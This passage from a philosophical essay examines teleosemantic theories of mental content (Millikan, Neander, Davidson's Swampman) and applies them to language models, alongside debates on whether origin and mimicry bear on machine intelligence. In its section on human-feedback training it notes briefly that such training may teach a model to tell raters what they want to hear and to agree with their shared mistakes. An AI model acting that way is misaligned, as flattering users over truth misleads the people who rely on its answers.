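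Robert Cummins offered a rival account in 1975 that doesn't depend on history. He defined a part's function as what it contributes to some complex activity of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump blood because that is what it contributes to circulation, whatever happened to earlier hearts. This account has trouble explaining malfunction, because a part that now contributes nothing would have no function to fail at. Some of Cummins's allies reply that biology doesn't need the concept of malfunction, and others define it as statistically unusual functioning. The statistical definition seems wrong for epidemics, since a disease is still a malfunction when most people have it. It would not help much with the frog either, because snapping at pellets would no longer count as a mistake for a frog that lived among them.

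### Dretske, Millikan and Neander

Fred Dretske began by defining indication. One state, R, indicates another, C, if the probability of C when R occurs is 1, given normal background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighborhood where only visitors ring doorbells, but it would no longer do so if squirrels learned to press the buttons. Indication can't be wrong, so to allow for misrepresentation, Dretske proposed that R represents C when R has the function of indicating C, even if it sometimes fails to.

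He then found a problem with his own proposal. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, and so downwards into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Nothing in the bacteria's history seems to determine which function the magnets have.

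In 1986 Dretske concluded that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing has states with definite content. Its state can't just mean a particular list of signs, because the creature can always add to the list. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. Requiring learning would also deny content to any perception that an animal doesn't have to learn. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for content in general, only for the kind that can explain behavior.

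Ruth Millikan approached the problem through the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. The frog's prey-catching system helped earlier frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal that system uses means something like "frog food here". The signal is false when a pellet sets it off. The signal need not have been reliable, as long as it was right often enough for the frogs to benefit.

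Millikan's account relies on evolution but also covers learning. An octopus can produce a camouflage pattern that no octopus has ever worn, and the pattern still has a function because the mechanism that produces it evolved to hide octopuses. She argues that a person's newly learned concept likewise gets its function from an evolved mechanism for learning.

Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's theory with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red things. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see red, and this keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state spread only because it kept kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk happily into a crowd of them if somebody plants a red flag there.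 Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning, but many readers will find it more natural to say that the kimu sees red.

Karen Neander's theory gives that more natural answer. She ties a state's meaning to what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favored them for detecting it. They respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what their signal means. By her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but been unlucky. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, does misperceive when it snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, as it may do. Neander's account is about perception, and learned concepts would need a further explanation.

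So the frog's error over the pellet, which first made functions look attractive, is an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Both agree that content needs a history of selection. This history need not be evolutionary. David Papineau and Dretske both allow learning during an animal's life to count as selection, and Justin Garson has suggested that it is enough for some structures in the brain to persist while others disappear, even if nothing reproduces. Garson's suggestion would make it easier to count the training of a neural network as selection, since training usually adjusts one set of parameters and involves no reproduction.

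### Davidson's Swampman

Donald Davidson raised the best-known objection to this view in 1987, against his own theory of content, which was historical but did not use biological functions. In his thought experiment, Davidson is walking through a swamp when lightning vaporises him. At the same moment, material in the swamp comes together by chance to form a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. This Swampman walks and talks as Davidson did. In the retelling in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014), Swampman greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers, and nobody notices the difference.

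If selected-effects functions fix content, Swampman has no thoughts. On this view, a state has content only if it, or the mechanism that produced it, has a function, and a state or mechanism has a function only if it exists now because of what earlier ones of its kind did. Swampman's brain exists by accident, so nothing in it has a function and his states have no content. He does not believe that he is in a swamp or want to get out of it, and if he says "It's raining" in the rain, he isn't right, because he hasn't expressed a belief.

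Part of this view is easy to accept. Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, because he wasn't there, and if he believes he owns Davidson's house, he is wrong. Many philosophers also believe, for reasons unrelated to evolution, that what "water" refers to depends partly on a speaker's surroundings. It is much harder to accept that Swampman has no true or false thoughts at all, even about a chair he is walking around.

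Consciousness raises a further problem for the view that content depends on history. Many philosophers hold that experience depends only on the body's present physical state. If they are right, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato. Presumably it also seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that seeming is a state with content, which the historical view says he can't have. Dretske avoided the contradiction by holding that experience also depends on history, so Swampman feels nothing. Other defenders of the view would have to say that he has the sensation although nothing seems red to him, or that such seemings can't be true or false in the ordinary way.

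### Replies to the objection

Dretske accepted the result and tried to make it less odd. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles, by chance, a copy of his old Tercel, except that the needle on the copy's fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Dretske says it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, as we are tempted to do, because nobody designed it to measure fuel or anything else. If we can correct our first reaction to the car, he argues, we can correct our first reaction to Swampman. But a person might readily give up the claim that the gauge is broken and still be sure that Swampman is thinking.

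Neander explained why the first reaction might be unreliable. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the result of natural selection, so we have learned to infer functions from appearances. That inference works well for real animals, but not for a case we invented to make it fail.

Millikan, Neander and Papineau have also argued that the case is irrelevant. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes the same doesn't refute them, because that liquid wouldn't be water. If teleosemantics is a discovery about what thoughts really are, an imaginary being who merely seems to have thoughts doesn't refute it either. This argument is fair as long as the theory succeeds with real creatures, but neither teleosemantics nor any rival has yet made it clear how we think about democracy, quarks or tomorrow.

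Nicholas Shea offers a more moderate reply. As Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman's mental states have no settled content when he first appears. But once Swampman starts interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback, some of his internal states will persist because they lead to success, and those states acquire content. He might soon have thoughts about the chairs and doors he uses, but thoughts about Julius Caesar would presumably take longer.

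Shea's view that Swampman soon acquires thoughts is much easier to believe than the view that he never has any, but it leaves a smaller version of the puzzle. Suppose Swampman reaches for a glass on his first morning and again a week later. The same circuits guide his hand and he gets the glass both times, yet on Shea's view only the later reach involves a state about the glass. Shea can reply that by then Swampman's record of success provides a standard for judging the state. Whether this is a good answer depends on whether content is meant to explain what Swampman does or to supply a standard for judging it.

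### Real animals in place of Swampman

Peters tries to counter the defense that Swampman is imaginary. If animals evolved states with content from states without it, there must have been a first animal with a contentful state. Peters calls her C1. A random mutation gives C1 an internal state, R, that occurs when some feature of her surroundings, X, is present, such as a snake. R makes her behave in a way that helps her survive, so she lives longer and passes R on to many offspring.

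The offspring have R because it helped their mother, so their R has a history of selection, though a very short one, while C1's R has no such history. Teleosemantics therefore implies that the offspring represent X and C1 does not, even though they all react to X in exactly the same way. C1 is a real Swampman case, and Papineau had conceded that actual Swampman cases would "provide concrete evidence that teleosemantics is false".

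One objection is that evolution is gradual, so no animal suddenly gained a representation that its parent lacked. Peters answers that there must still have been a first state that counted as a representation, however little it differed from what came before. This assumes that representation has a sharp beginning, which someone who thinks it came in degrees can deny. But Peters only needs C1 and her offspring to behave alike while differing in content to some degree, and teleosemantics seems to imply that they do.

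A defender could also accept the verdict on C1. Swampman troubles us because he seems to talk about philosophy, whereas C1 is a primitive animal with one new reflex, and few people have firm opinions about whether that reflex represents anything. Papineau's concession also allowed for a few exceptions to keep the theory simple. Peters denies that C1 is an isolated exception, and he has a point, since any useful state that arises by mutation has a first owner. But his argument shows only that the puzzling cases are real and common, not that the verdict on each of them is as hard to believe as the verdict on Swampman.

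### The vector grounding problem

Language models raise the same issue in practice. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, in which every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Language models work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than symbols like those in a dictionary. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector could be about coconuts when the model has only received text.

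They borrow two conditions from the philosophy of mind. An internal state must carry information about what it represents, and selection or learning must have given it the function of doing so. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who have seen coconuts write about them, so the text carries information about coconuts. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what other people have said and written. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more doubtful, because people constantly write about things that are absent, long gone or made up, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

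The second condition is harder, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training meets it. During training, parameter settings that reduce the model's errors tend to survive, much as traits that improve fitness do. Mutations are random, whereas training moves each parameter in a direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters, because either process creates a goal, and so a difference between doing well and doing badly. They seem right, since teleosemantics needs an effect that explains why a structure persisted, and a structure can persist because of its effects whether the changes that produced it were random or guided.

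In pretraining, a model scores well by predicting the next word, and it can do this without regard to what the words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. A model that had to continue a physics textbook, for example, would benefit from some grasp of physics. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar argument about efficiency. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network with limited room does better to track the situation than to memorize the descriptions. They distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from ultimate functions it may serve by doing so.

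The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place and flip black and white discs. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on nothing but lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They then trained a separate program, a probe, to read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Later researchers changed the internal state that stood for one disc from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so it was using its record of the board. The network also did equally well on games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorized games.

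An example from biology supports the idea that a means to an end can itself be a function. Neander describes an imaginary gene that changes an antelope's blood so that it absorbs more oxygen, which lets the antelope climb higher and find richer grass. Natural selection favors the gene for every step in this chain. Similarly, training may favor a state because it tracks the board and thereby helps predict moves. But the list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position, so tracking the board is close to tracking the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pretraining to produce functions directed at the world only in limited areas, because most text isn't governed by rules as strict as Othello's.

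### What human feedback adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of a model's answers to the same question and rank them by criteria such as truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the correct answer to a question is "Canberra", success now depends on a fact about Australia as well as on which word usually comes next. An internal state that persists because it helps the model give true answers has the function of carrying information about the world. A false answer then counts as misrepresentation in the full sense, so a model that sometimes makes things up can still have states with content.

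This argument has a gap like the one between flies and small dark things. Raters reward what they believe, so if they share a mistake, a model that repeats it will do better than one that corrects it. The training may therefore have selected for agreeing with raters, and for truth only where the raters were right. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to language models, describe this stage of training as teaching a model to tell people what they want to hear. Millikan's approach might help if the raters were usually right and the training worked because they were. Training that rewards a model for writing programs that run correctly avoids the problem, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

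Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the argument altogether. He finds teleosemantics convincing for frogs because a frog whose detector misfires goes hungry. Nothing comparable happens to a language model, which only has to satisfy people, so he says it borrows its link to the world from them. A child, by contrast, knows cats by sight, touch and sound before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to what she knows. Cojocariu is right that this difference is important, but borrowing doesn't obviously disqualify the model, because we also came to think about uranium by borrowing from other people. To exclude the model, he needs the further claim that borrowed content must eventually rest on the thinker's own encounters with things. That claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from teleosemantics.

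Williams looks for content in structure instead. Language models arrange colour words in roughly the pattern of the colours' actual similarities, and they arrange events along a line in the order in which they happened. He warns that such matches are easy to find, because almost any structure resembles some other structure. A match gives a state content only if the system exploits it to succeed at a task, as a rat may do when it plans a route using brain cells whose connections mirror the layout of its surroundings. The model's pattern might also match the world only because it matches a pattern in language, and the match with language might be what explains the model's success. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the real world, but that no one has yet shown that they do.

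Landau and Keren make a related point about the popular hypothesis that large models develop similar internal structures because they all approximate the same reality. Two models' internal states may match closely without being about anything in particular, since similarity doesn't show what would count as an error. They cite later work which found that bigger models also have more accidental similarities, and that much of the reported similarity disappears after correcting for this. They suggest examining what each state does for the rest of the model, and think Shea's account could then apply to machines that learn.

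In a Brains Blog post that followed their 2026 paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots as a clearer case. They think attaching a finished language model to a robot's body gives the model's states no new content, because the robot's successes and failures change nothing inside the model. Newer systems learn from images, words and movements together, and some of their internal states persist because they help the robot succeed at its tasks. They also raise the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept, since its training rewarded such different things.

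### Meaning and ability

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply their theory to a machine version of Swampman. They imagine an untrained model whose randomly set parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers to every question. But on this theory, the untrained model's states represent nothing because it has no history, and its answers are correct or incorrect only to a human reader. A short period of further training would start to change that.

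An examiner could not tell these two models apart, or Davidson from Swampman, however long the test. Swampman would learn a new language as quickly as Davidson, and the two would score the same on Legg and Hutter's formula. So if intelligence is ability, teleosemantics gives us no reason to rank Swampman lower. The theory could affect the ranking only if some abilities require meaning. Knowing the capital of Australia may be one of them, since knowledge has to be knowledge of something, but Swampman would still answer "Canberra" and be marked correct.

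The theory matters more if intelligence means having thought or reason at all, as it did for Block. Thoughts have content, so on a strict historical theory Swampman has no thoughts and is not intelligent in Block's sense. Block's own view implies that Swampman is intelligent, because he processes information exactly as Davidson did. A compromise is possible if, as some philosophers believe, there is a "narrow" kind of content that depends only on what is inside the head. Swampman would have as much of this as Davidson. If reasoning needs only narrow content, he can reason from the moment he appears, even if his thoughts are not yet true or false of anything in the world.

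Jerry Fodor argued that psychology should ignore history, because sciences group things by what they can cause and Swampman's states can cause whatever Davidson's could. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that biologists don't group things this way, since a dialysis patient's failed kidney is still a kidney although it no longer filters blood. This is a good defense of using history to classify things, and perhaps to assign content. It also shows that how a thing is classified doesn't settle what it can do, since the patient has a kidney and still needs dialysis.

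Teleosemantics also does not support Patel's practice of marking a learner down for the amount of data it used. On this view, a state gets its content from the effect that selection favored, not from the number of trials it took. AlphaZero's internal states could have represented the board just as well if it had learned from far fewer games.

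## The view that origin is evidence about how a performance is produced

On this view, a system's origin is evidence about how it produces its behavior, though origin is not itself part of intelligence or meaning. Someone can therefore reject teleosemantics and still want to know where a mind came from. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued for this view in February 2026, in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous about the *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks.

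According to the commentary, we judge other people intelligent by their behavior and conversation, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replied that we never go by behavior alone. We understand intelligence from our own case, and we credit it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something similar. In this inference to the best explanation, we look for the best account of the behavior given everything else we know. With another person, we know that a human brain produced the behavior, and perhaps that she had no phone to help her. This knowledge is relevant even though nobody understands in detail how the brain produces the behavior.

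Maudlin compared this with buying fruit. In a grocery store, he can tell at a glance that something grew on a plant. A glance would no longer be enough if he knew that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. There would then be another likely explanation of why something looked like an apple. Similarly, large teams of engineers built computers, which did not grow up or go to school. Maudlin concluded that the inference from behavior to intelligence can fail for a present-day computer even if it succeeds for a person who behaves similarly. He denied that this was a prejudice in favor of life on Earth. He said the inference would be much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

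Konigsberg (2026) makes the same argument about pain in *Beyond Behavior*. When a woman tells us she is in pain, we know that she has a nervous system that carries signals of injury, that she learned what pain is by being hurt as a child, and that pain helped her ancestors survive. Each of these facts supports her report. If a machine produces the same words, those words are our only evidence that it is in pain.

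Another commenter asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a system that worked very differently from us intelligent because of its performance alone. He said no, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output. He added that the table's impossible size doesn't matter, and that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the universe.

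This answer claims more than his argument about evidence supports. The table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, but inference to the best explanation doesn't need a guarantee. If every unintelligent way of producing some output were far-fetched enough, intelligence would be the best explanation of it. Maudlin also assumes that language models are unintelligent when he uses them as his example, but that is what he and the *Nature* commentary disagree about.

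### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how history can change what a test result means. Suppose a competent system passes a certain test with probability 0.9. An incompetent system passes with probability 0.01 if it cannot have seen the questions, but with probability 0.5 if it may have memorised the answers. Before the test, we think the system is as likely to be competent as not. If f is the probability that an incompetent system passes, Bayes' theorem gives

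Pr(competent | pass) = 0.9 / (0.9 + f)

If recall is impossible, a pass makes it about 0.99 probable that the system is competent. If the system may have memorised the answers, the probability is only 0.64. In this example, the history makes it easier for an incompetent system to pass but does not affect how well a competent one does. The pass is still some evidence of competence, because it raises the probability from one half to 0.64, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a failure.

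Suppose we give both systems fresh problems of the same kind that recall doesn't help solve, and an incompetent system has a 0.02 probability of passing. A pass on these problems alone makes the probability of competence about 0.98 for both systems. If luck on one test is independent of luck on the other, combining this pass with the earlier one gives 0.9998 and 0.988. The gap between the two systems shrinks from 35 percentage points to about one, so origin makes little difference once we have this more direct evidence of competence.

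### Screening off

Philosophers say that one fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second has nothing further to tell us about the question. Let C be the claim that a system is competent, M a full description of its present mechanism, and H its history. M screens off H if

Pr(C | M and H) = Pr(C | M)

This equation must hold if ability depends only on the present mechanism and the conditions it works in. In the extreme case of Swampman, we know that he is an exact copy of Davidson, so his strange origin gives us no reason to doubt his abilities. A defender of teleosemantics, however, would reject the equation for the content of Swampman's thoughts.

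Nobody has a full description of a brain or a large neural network, so history becomes less important only gradually, as direct evidence of the mechanism accumulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues for gathering such evidence. They think researchers pay too much attention to whether an animal succeeds at a task, since many different mechanisms could explain success, and they recommend "signature testing", which also looks at errors, limits and biases. For example, a pupil who copied his sums and one who worked them out may both get full marks, but they will make different kinds of mistakes when they do go wrong.

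Researchers can also study the mechanism by altering it. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Cameron Buckner described an experiment on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its makers turned off the part that searches through future moves, leaving it to choose moves by pattern recognition alone, and it still played at the level of a skilled human. The test showed that AlphaGo's strength did not depend entirely on looking ahead, which nobody could have learned from its victories. Buckner also pointed to work in which researchers alter a language model's internal activity to find out which steps it uses, as others did with Othello-GPT.

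History is harder to do without than the example with fresh problems suggests. To know that a problem is fresh, an examiner has to know what the system trained on, or else write the problem after training has finished. Even a new problem may be an old one with different names in it. So an examiner who wants to judge by ability alone still needs some history to choose the questions. (How much leaked questions raise real scores is a separate matter.)

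### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have argued about this kind of inference for more than a century. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to do it regularly. This history was good evidence of the mechanism because it showed that trial and error could account for the trick. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

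In 1894 Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes two versions of the rule that psychologists have used. When the evidence fits both explanations, researchers should accept the lower one on the conservative version, but on the restraining version they should only avoid accepting the higher one yet. He objects that the conservative version reduces the risk of overestimating animals by raising the risk of underestimating them, when researchers could suspend judgment instead. But he allows that background knowledge can favor the lower explanation. For example, fruit flies probably have brains too small for thinking about their own thoughts.

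Many psychologists defend Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations. But Morgan thought that the simplest explanation of an animal's behavior was often that it thinks as we do, and that the canon was needed to resist this explanation. He defended the canon on evolutionary grounds. On one interpretation, he reasoned that higher faculties develop out of lower ones and so should be rarer in nature. Sober wrote in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000) that Morgan's argument does not work, but he has since changed his mind and defends it with Clatterbuck in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (2025).

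### Evolutionary parsimony

The primatologist Frans de Waal used evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion about apes. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) describes a chimpanzee called Georgia who would fill her mouth with water when visitors approached, mingle with the other chimpanzees, wait for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. He thinks she intended to surprise them. He argues that because humans and apes are close relatives, if they act alike, it is simpler to suppose that they have similar mental processes than that a large mental difference evolved in a short time.

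De Waal also discusses Binti Jua, a gorilla at a Chicago zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell 20 feet into her enclosure, and carried him to a door. Some scientists pointed out that people had raised her and taught her to be a mother using a stuffed animal, and suggested that the rescue might have been only confused maternal instinct. De Waal complained that nobody would discount a man's rescue of a dog because he had grown up around a kennel. He is right that this is a double standard, but the scientists were also right to ask about her training, since it suggested another explanation. De Waal's evidence about the rescue itself is a better reply. Binti Jua was carrying her own 17-month-old infant at the time, and she was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla.

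Sober worked out when reasoning like de Waal's is sound. Suppose I know that a mental state, such as pain, makes me behave in a certain way, and I see another creature behave similarly. It might have the same mental state, or some other mechanism might produce its behavior. Sober thinks we should ask whether a common cause connects the two minds, and shared ancestry can be such a cause. Critics of such inferences often object that my own mind is too small a sample, but Sober thinks this misses the point. He compares the two minds to two urns of colored balls. I learn nothing about one urn by drawing a thousand balls from the other if their contents are independent, but even a small sample may be informative if their contents are related.

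Suppose the ancestors of both species had neither the behavior nor either mechanism. If both species now have M, it need have evolved only once, before their lineages separated. If one has M and the other has A, at least two changes must have taken place. Biologists call the preference for fewer changes cladistic parsimony. Sober justifies it here with three assumptions: a species is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, no change is either certain or impossible, and lineages evolve independently after they separate. It follows that

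Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

The fact that I have M therefore favors the hypothesis that the other creature has M over the hypothesis that it has A.

The evidence is usually stronger for closer relatives. In Sober's model, the correlation between two species is the product of the correlations along the branches that connect them. Suppose two sister species each have a correlation of 0.9 with their latest common ancestor. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose also that this ancestor has a correlation of 0.8 with an older one, from which a more distant cousin descends. If evolution proceeds at the same rate on every branch, the cousin's correlation with the older ancestor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its correlation with either sister is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52.

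The inference fails if the behavior is not homologous, that is, if the two species did not inherit it from a common ancestor. Some ants capture and exploit other ants, which biologists call slave-making, but this behavior evolved separately from human slavery. Parsimony therefore gives no reason to think that ants and slave-owners have similar psychology. The inference also loses its force if the two species turn out to use different neural machinery for the same behavior. Shared ancestry is not enough without shared behavior, so researchers who want to argue from parsimony that chimpanzees form beliefs about other minds first have to find chimpanzees doing things that such beliefs would explain.

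Even when all the conditions hold, the conclusion is weaker than de Waal's. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) doubts that parsimony makes the humanlike explanation the more probable one. A trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, but a rise from 5% to 15%, for example, still leaves that probability low.

### Aliens, machines and convergent evolution

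Sober doubts that we can extrapolate from ourselves to extraterrestrials that evolved independently, because they share no ancestors with us. He thinks the same is arguably true of computers, because we built them to produce certain behaviors. He allows that we might credit them with minds, but we would have to argue from their behavior without relying on what goes on in us when we behave that way. His argument also makes it hard to extrapolate from ourselves to Maudlin's silicon alien, which would have an evolutionary history but not one it shares with us.

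Maudlin could reply that similar problems tend to produce similar solutions. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and wings are the standard example. A bat's wing consists of long fingers, a bird's developed from a forelimb, and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton, but all three generate lift. Memory may be another example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, so they don't look for worms that have gone bad. Cuttlefish also seem to remember what they ate, where and when, although their ancestors separated from those of jays and humans more than 550 million years ago.

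Convergence therefore supports Maudlin more on ability than on mechanism. If an alien evolved where survival required planning, we can expect it to plan, but not necessarily the way we do. A machine shares no ancestor with us, which removes one reason to think it works like us. But convergence shows that this is no reason to think it lacks an ability, any more than an insect's ancestry is a reason to think it can't fly.

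Common causes other than a shared ancestor could also connect two minds. Sober mentions that students of the same teacher may resemble one another because of what they learned. Language models learned from human writing, so their behavior is hardly independent of ours. Whether this supports an inference to similar mechanisms depends on how deep the influence goes, because a student can pick up a teacher's phrases without understanding them.

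### The mimicry argument

If a system exists to resemble something else, its origin is a reason to be especially cautious about what we infer from the resemblance. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) use butterflies as one example of mimicry in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Monarchs are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroys evolved a similar pattern because it keeps the same birds away, so the pattern is good evidence of poison in a monarch but not in a viceroy. A viceroy might still be toxic, but we would need other evidence to show it.

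A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is also a mimic. A person who says "hello" normally intends to greet somebody, but the toy says it because the manufacturer expected children to hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober think language models are mimics in the same way, because pretraining reinforces only what matches human text. If people had written different things about the same world, the model's answers would have been different. So we cannot infer that a model has a feeling because it produces the words a person would use to express that feeling. Children imitate too, but a child who repeats "blicket" in front of a blicket normally does so because she understands what the word refers to.

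This argument concerns what we are justified in believing and does not show that a mimic lacks consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober stay neutral on whether history could determine consciousness directly, as Dretske thought it did, but they reject the principle that we should give aliens and robots the same tests and draw the same conclusions. They assume that species capable of complex cooperation and communication have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. It would be an extraordinary coincidence, they argue, if we were almost the only conscious ones, so an alien that steps out of a spaceship and greets us should get the benefit of the doubt, while a robot designed to greet people should not. This gives Maudlin's alien some support that doesn't require a shared ancestor, though only on the question of consciousness.

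*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that a machine that responds as well as a person in every kind of interaction should be treated as a person would be. On this argument, anyone who treats it differently must rely on something outside the interaction, and therefore on a metaphysical commitment. Someone who doubts that the machine is conscious should then also doubt that other people are conscious. But a fact can be outside the interaction without being metaphysical. For example, learning that a rubber rattlesnake came from a toyshop is a good reason to stop fearing it, even if it looks exactly like a real one.

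### From consciousness to intelligence

Schwitzgebel and Pober's conclusion is about consciousness, but they apply the same reasoning to knowledge when they deny that a model shows it knows the capital of California by naming it correctly. Whether the reasoning extends to intelligence depends on the extent to which signs of intelligence can be present without intelligence. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that someone who copies you by holding up three fingers really is holding up three fingers. That person is a mimic only if the fingers are a sign of something else, such as membership of a club.

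Some signs of intelligence can be imitated without the ability they usually indicate. A confident tone, technical vocabulary and an orderly explanation usually indicate that a person understands a subject, but a model may produce them because human raters preferred answers that had them. The mimicry argument applies fully to these signs. It doesn't apply in the same way to solving a new problem, because solving the problem is itself an exercise of ability. For example, a program that correctly multiplies any two large numbers it is given, including pairs nobody has multiplied before, can do multiplication even if it was designed as a mimic. So if intelligence is present ability, knowing that a system is a mimic is a reason to disregard its manner and test it on new problems, but not a reason to discount its success on them.

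Mimicry can also produce the ability being mimicked. Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They add that a mimic seldom needs the actual ability, because most receivers are easy to fool. This is true of birds and of many people who chat with a program. Pretraining may require more than fooling a receiver does, because, as Goldstein and Levinstein argued, a model with some grasp of a subject will predict text about it better.

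Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training weakens the mimicry argument further. Developers can reward a model for correct answers and for reaching goals, and the argument would no longer apply to a model trained mainly by engaging with the world. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that current models still depend mostly on patterns from pretraining. But the argument may apply to some of a model's abilities and not to others. If training rewarded a model for programs that ran correctly, the model writes working programs partly because they work, even if it has a friendly tone only because people liked it.

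The argument is stronger if intelligence means having any thought or reason at all, as it does for Block. Block's lookup-table machine could solve fresh problems for an hour without thinking, so success alone doesn't show intelligence in this sense. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that such a machine could never evolve. If an evolved creature talks sensibly, we can rule out a lookup table from its history alone. To rule one out in a machine that engineers built, we need Shieber's calculation of how large the table would have to be.

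## The view that intelligence is efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a good chess player's skill shows intelligence and a chess program's does not. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that would have served for many other skills. The program's makers may have found a method that works only for chess. Chollet therefore agrees with Maudlin that origin is evidence. But he also proposes defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns starting knowledge ("priors") and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance, which makes priors and experience part of what one measures. He offers this definition as a guide for research and allows that others may be valid too.

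### Buying skill

Engineers can give a machine skill by writing their own knowledge into it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers found they had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought. An engineer who solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program has shown her own intelligence. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

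Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations with a good response to each, and treats any new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With enough examples, such a table could master any video game that allows unlimited practice, but it would never get better at generalising, which means handling situations unlike those in its examples. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it.

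### The formula

Chollet puts the definition in mathematical form. Slightly simplified, the intelligence of a learner over a set of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω_T is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, the series of situations, responses and feedback that a learner goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the learner to θ_T, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the score.

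The other terms compare lengths of programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H(S) its length in bits. Let B be the learner as it was before training, and H(S | B) the number of bits somebody would still have to write to get S if they already had B. The learner's priors are then

P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] / H(S)

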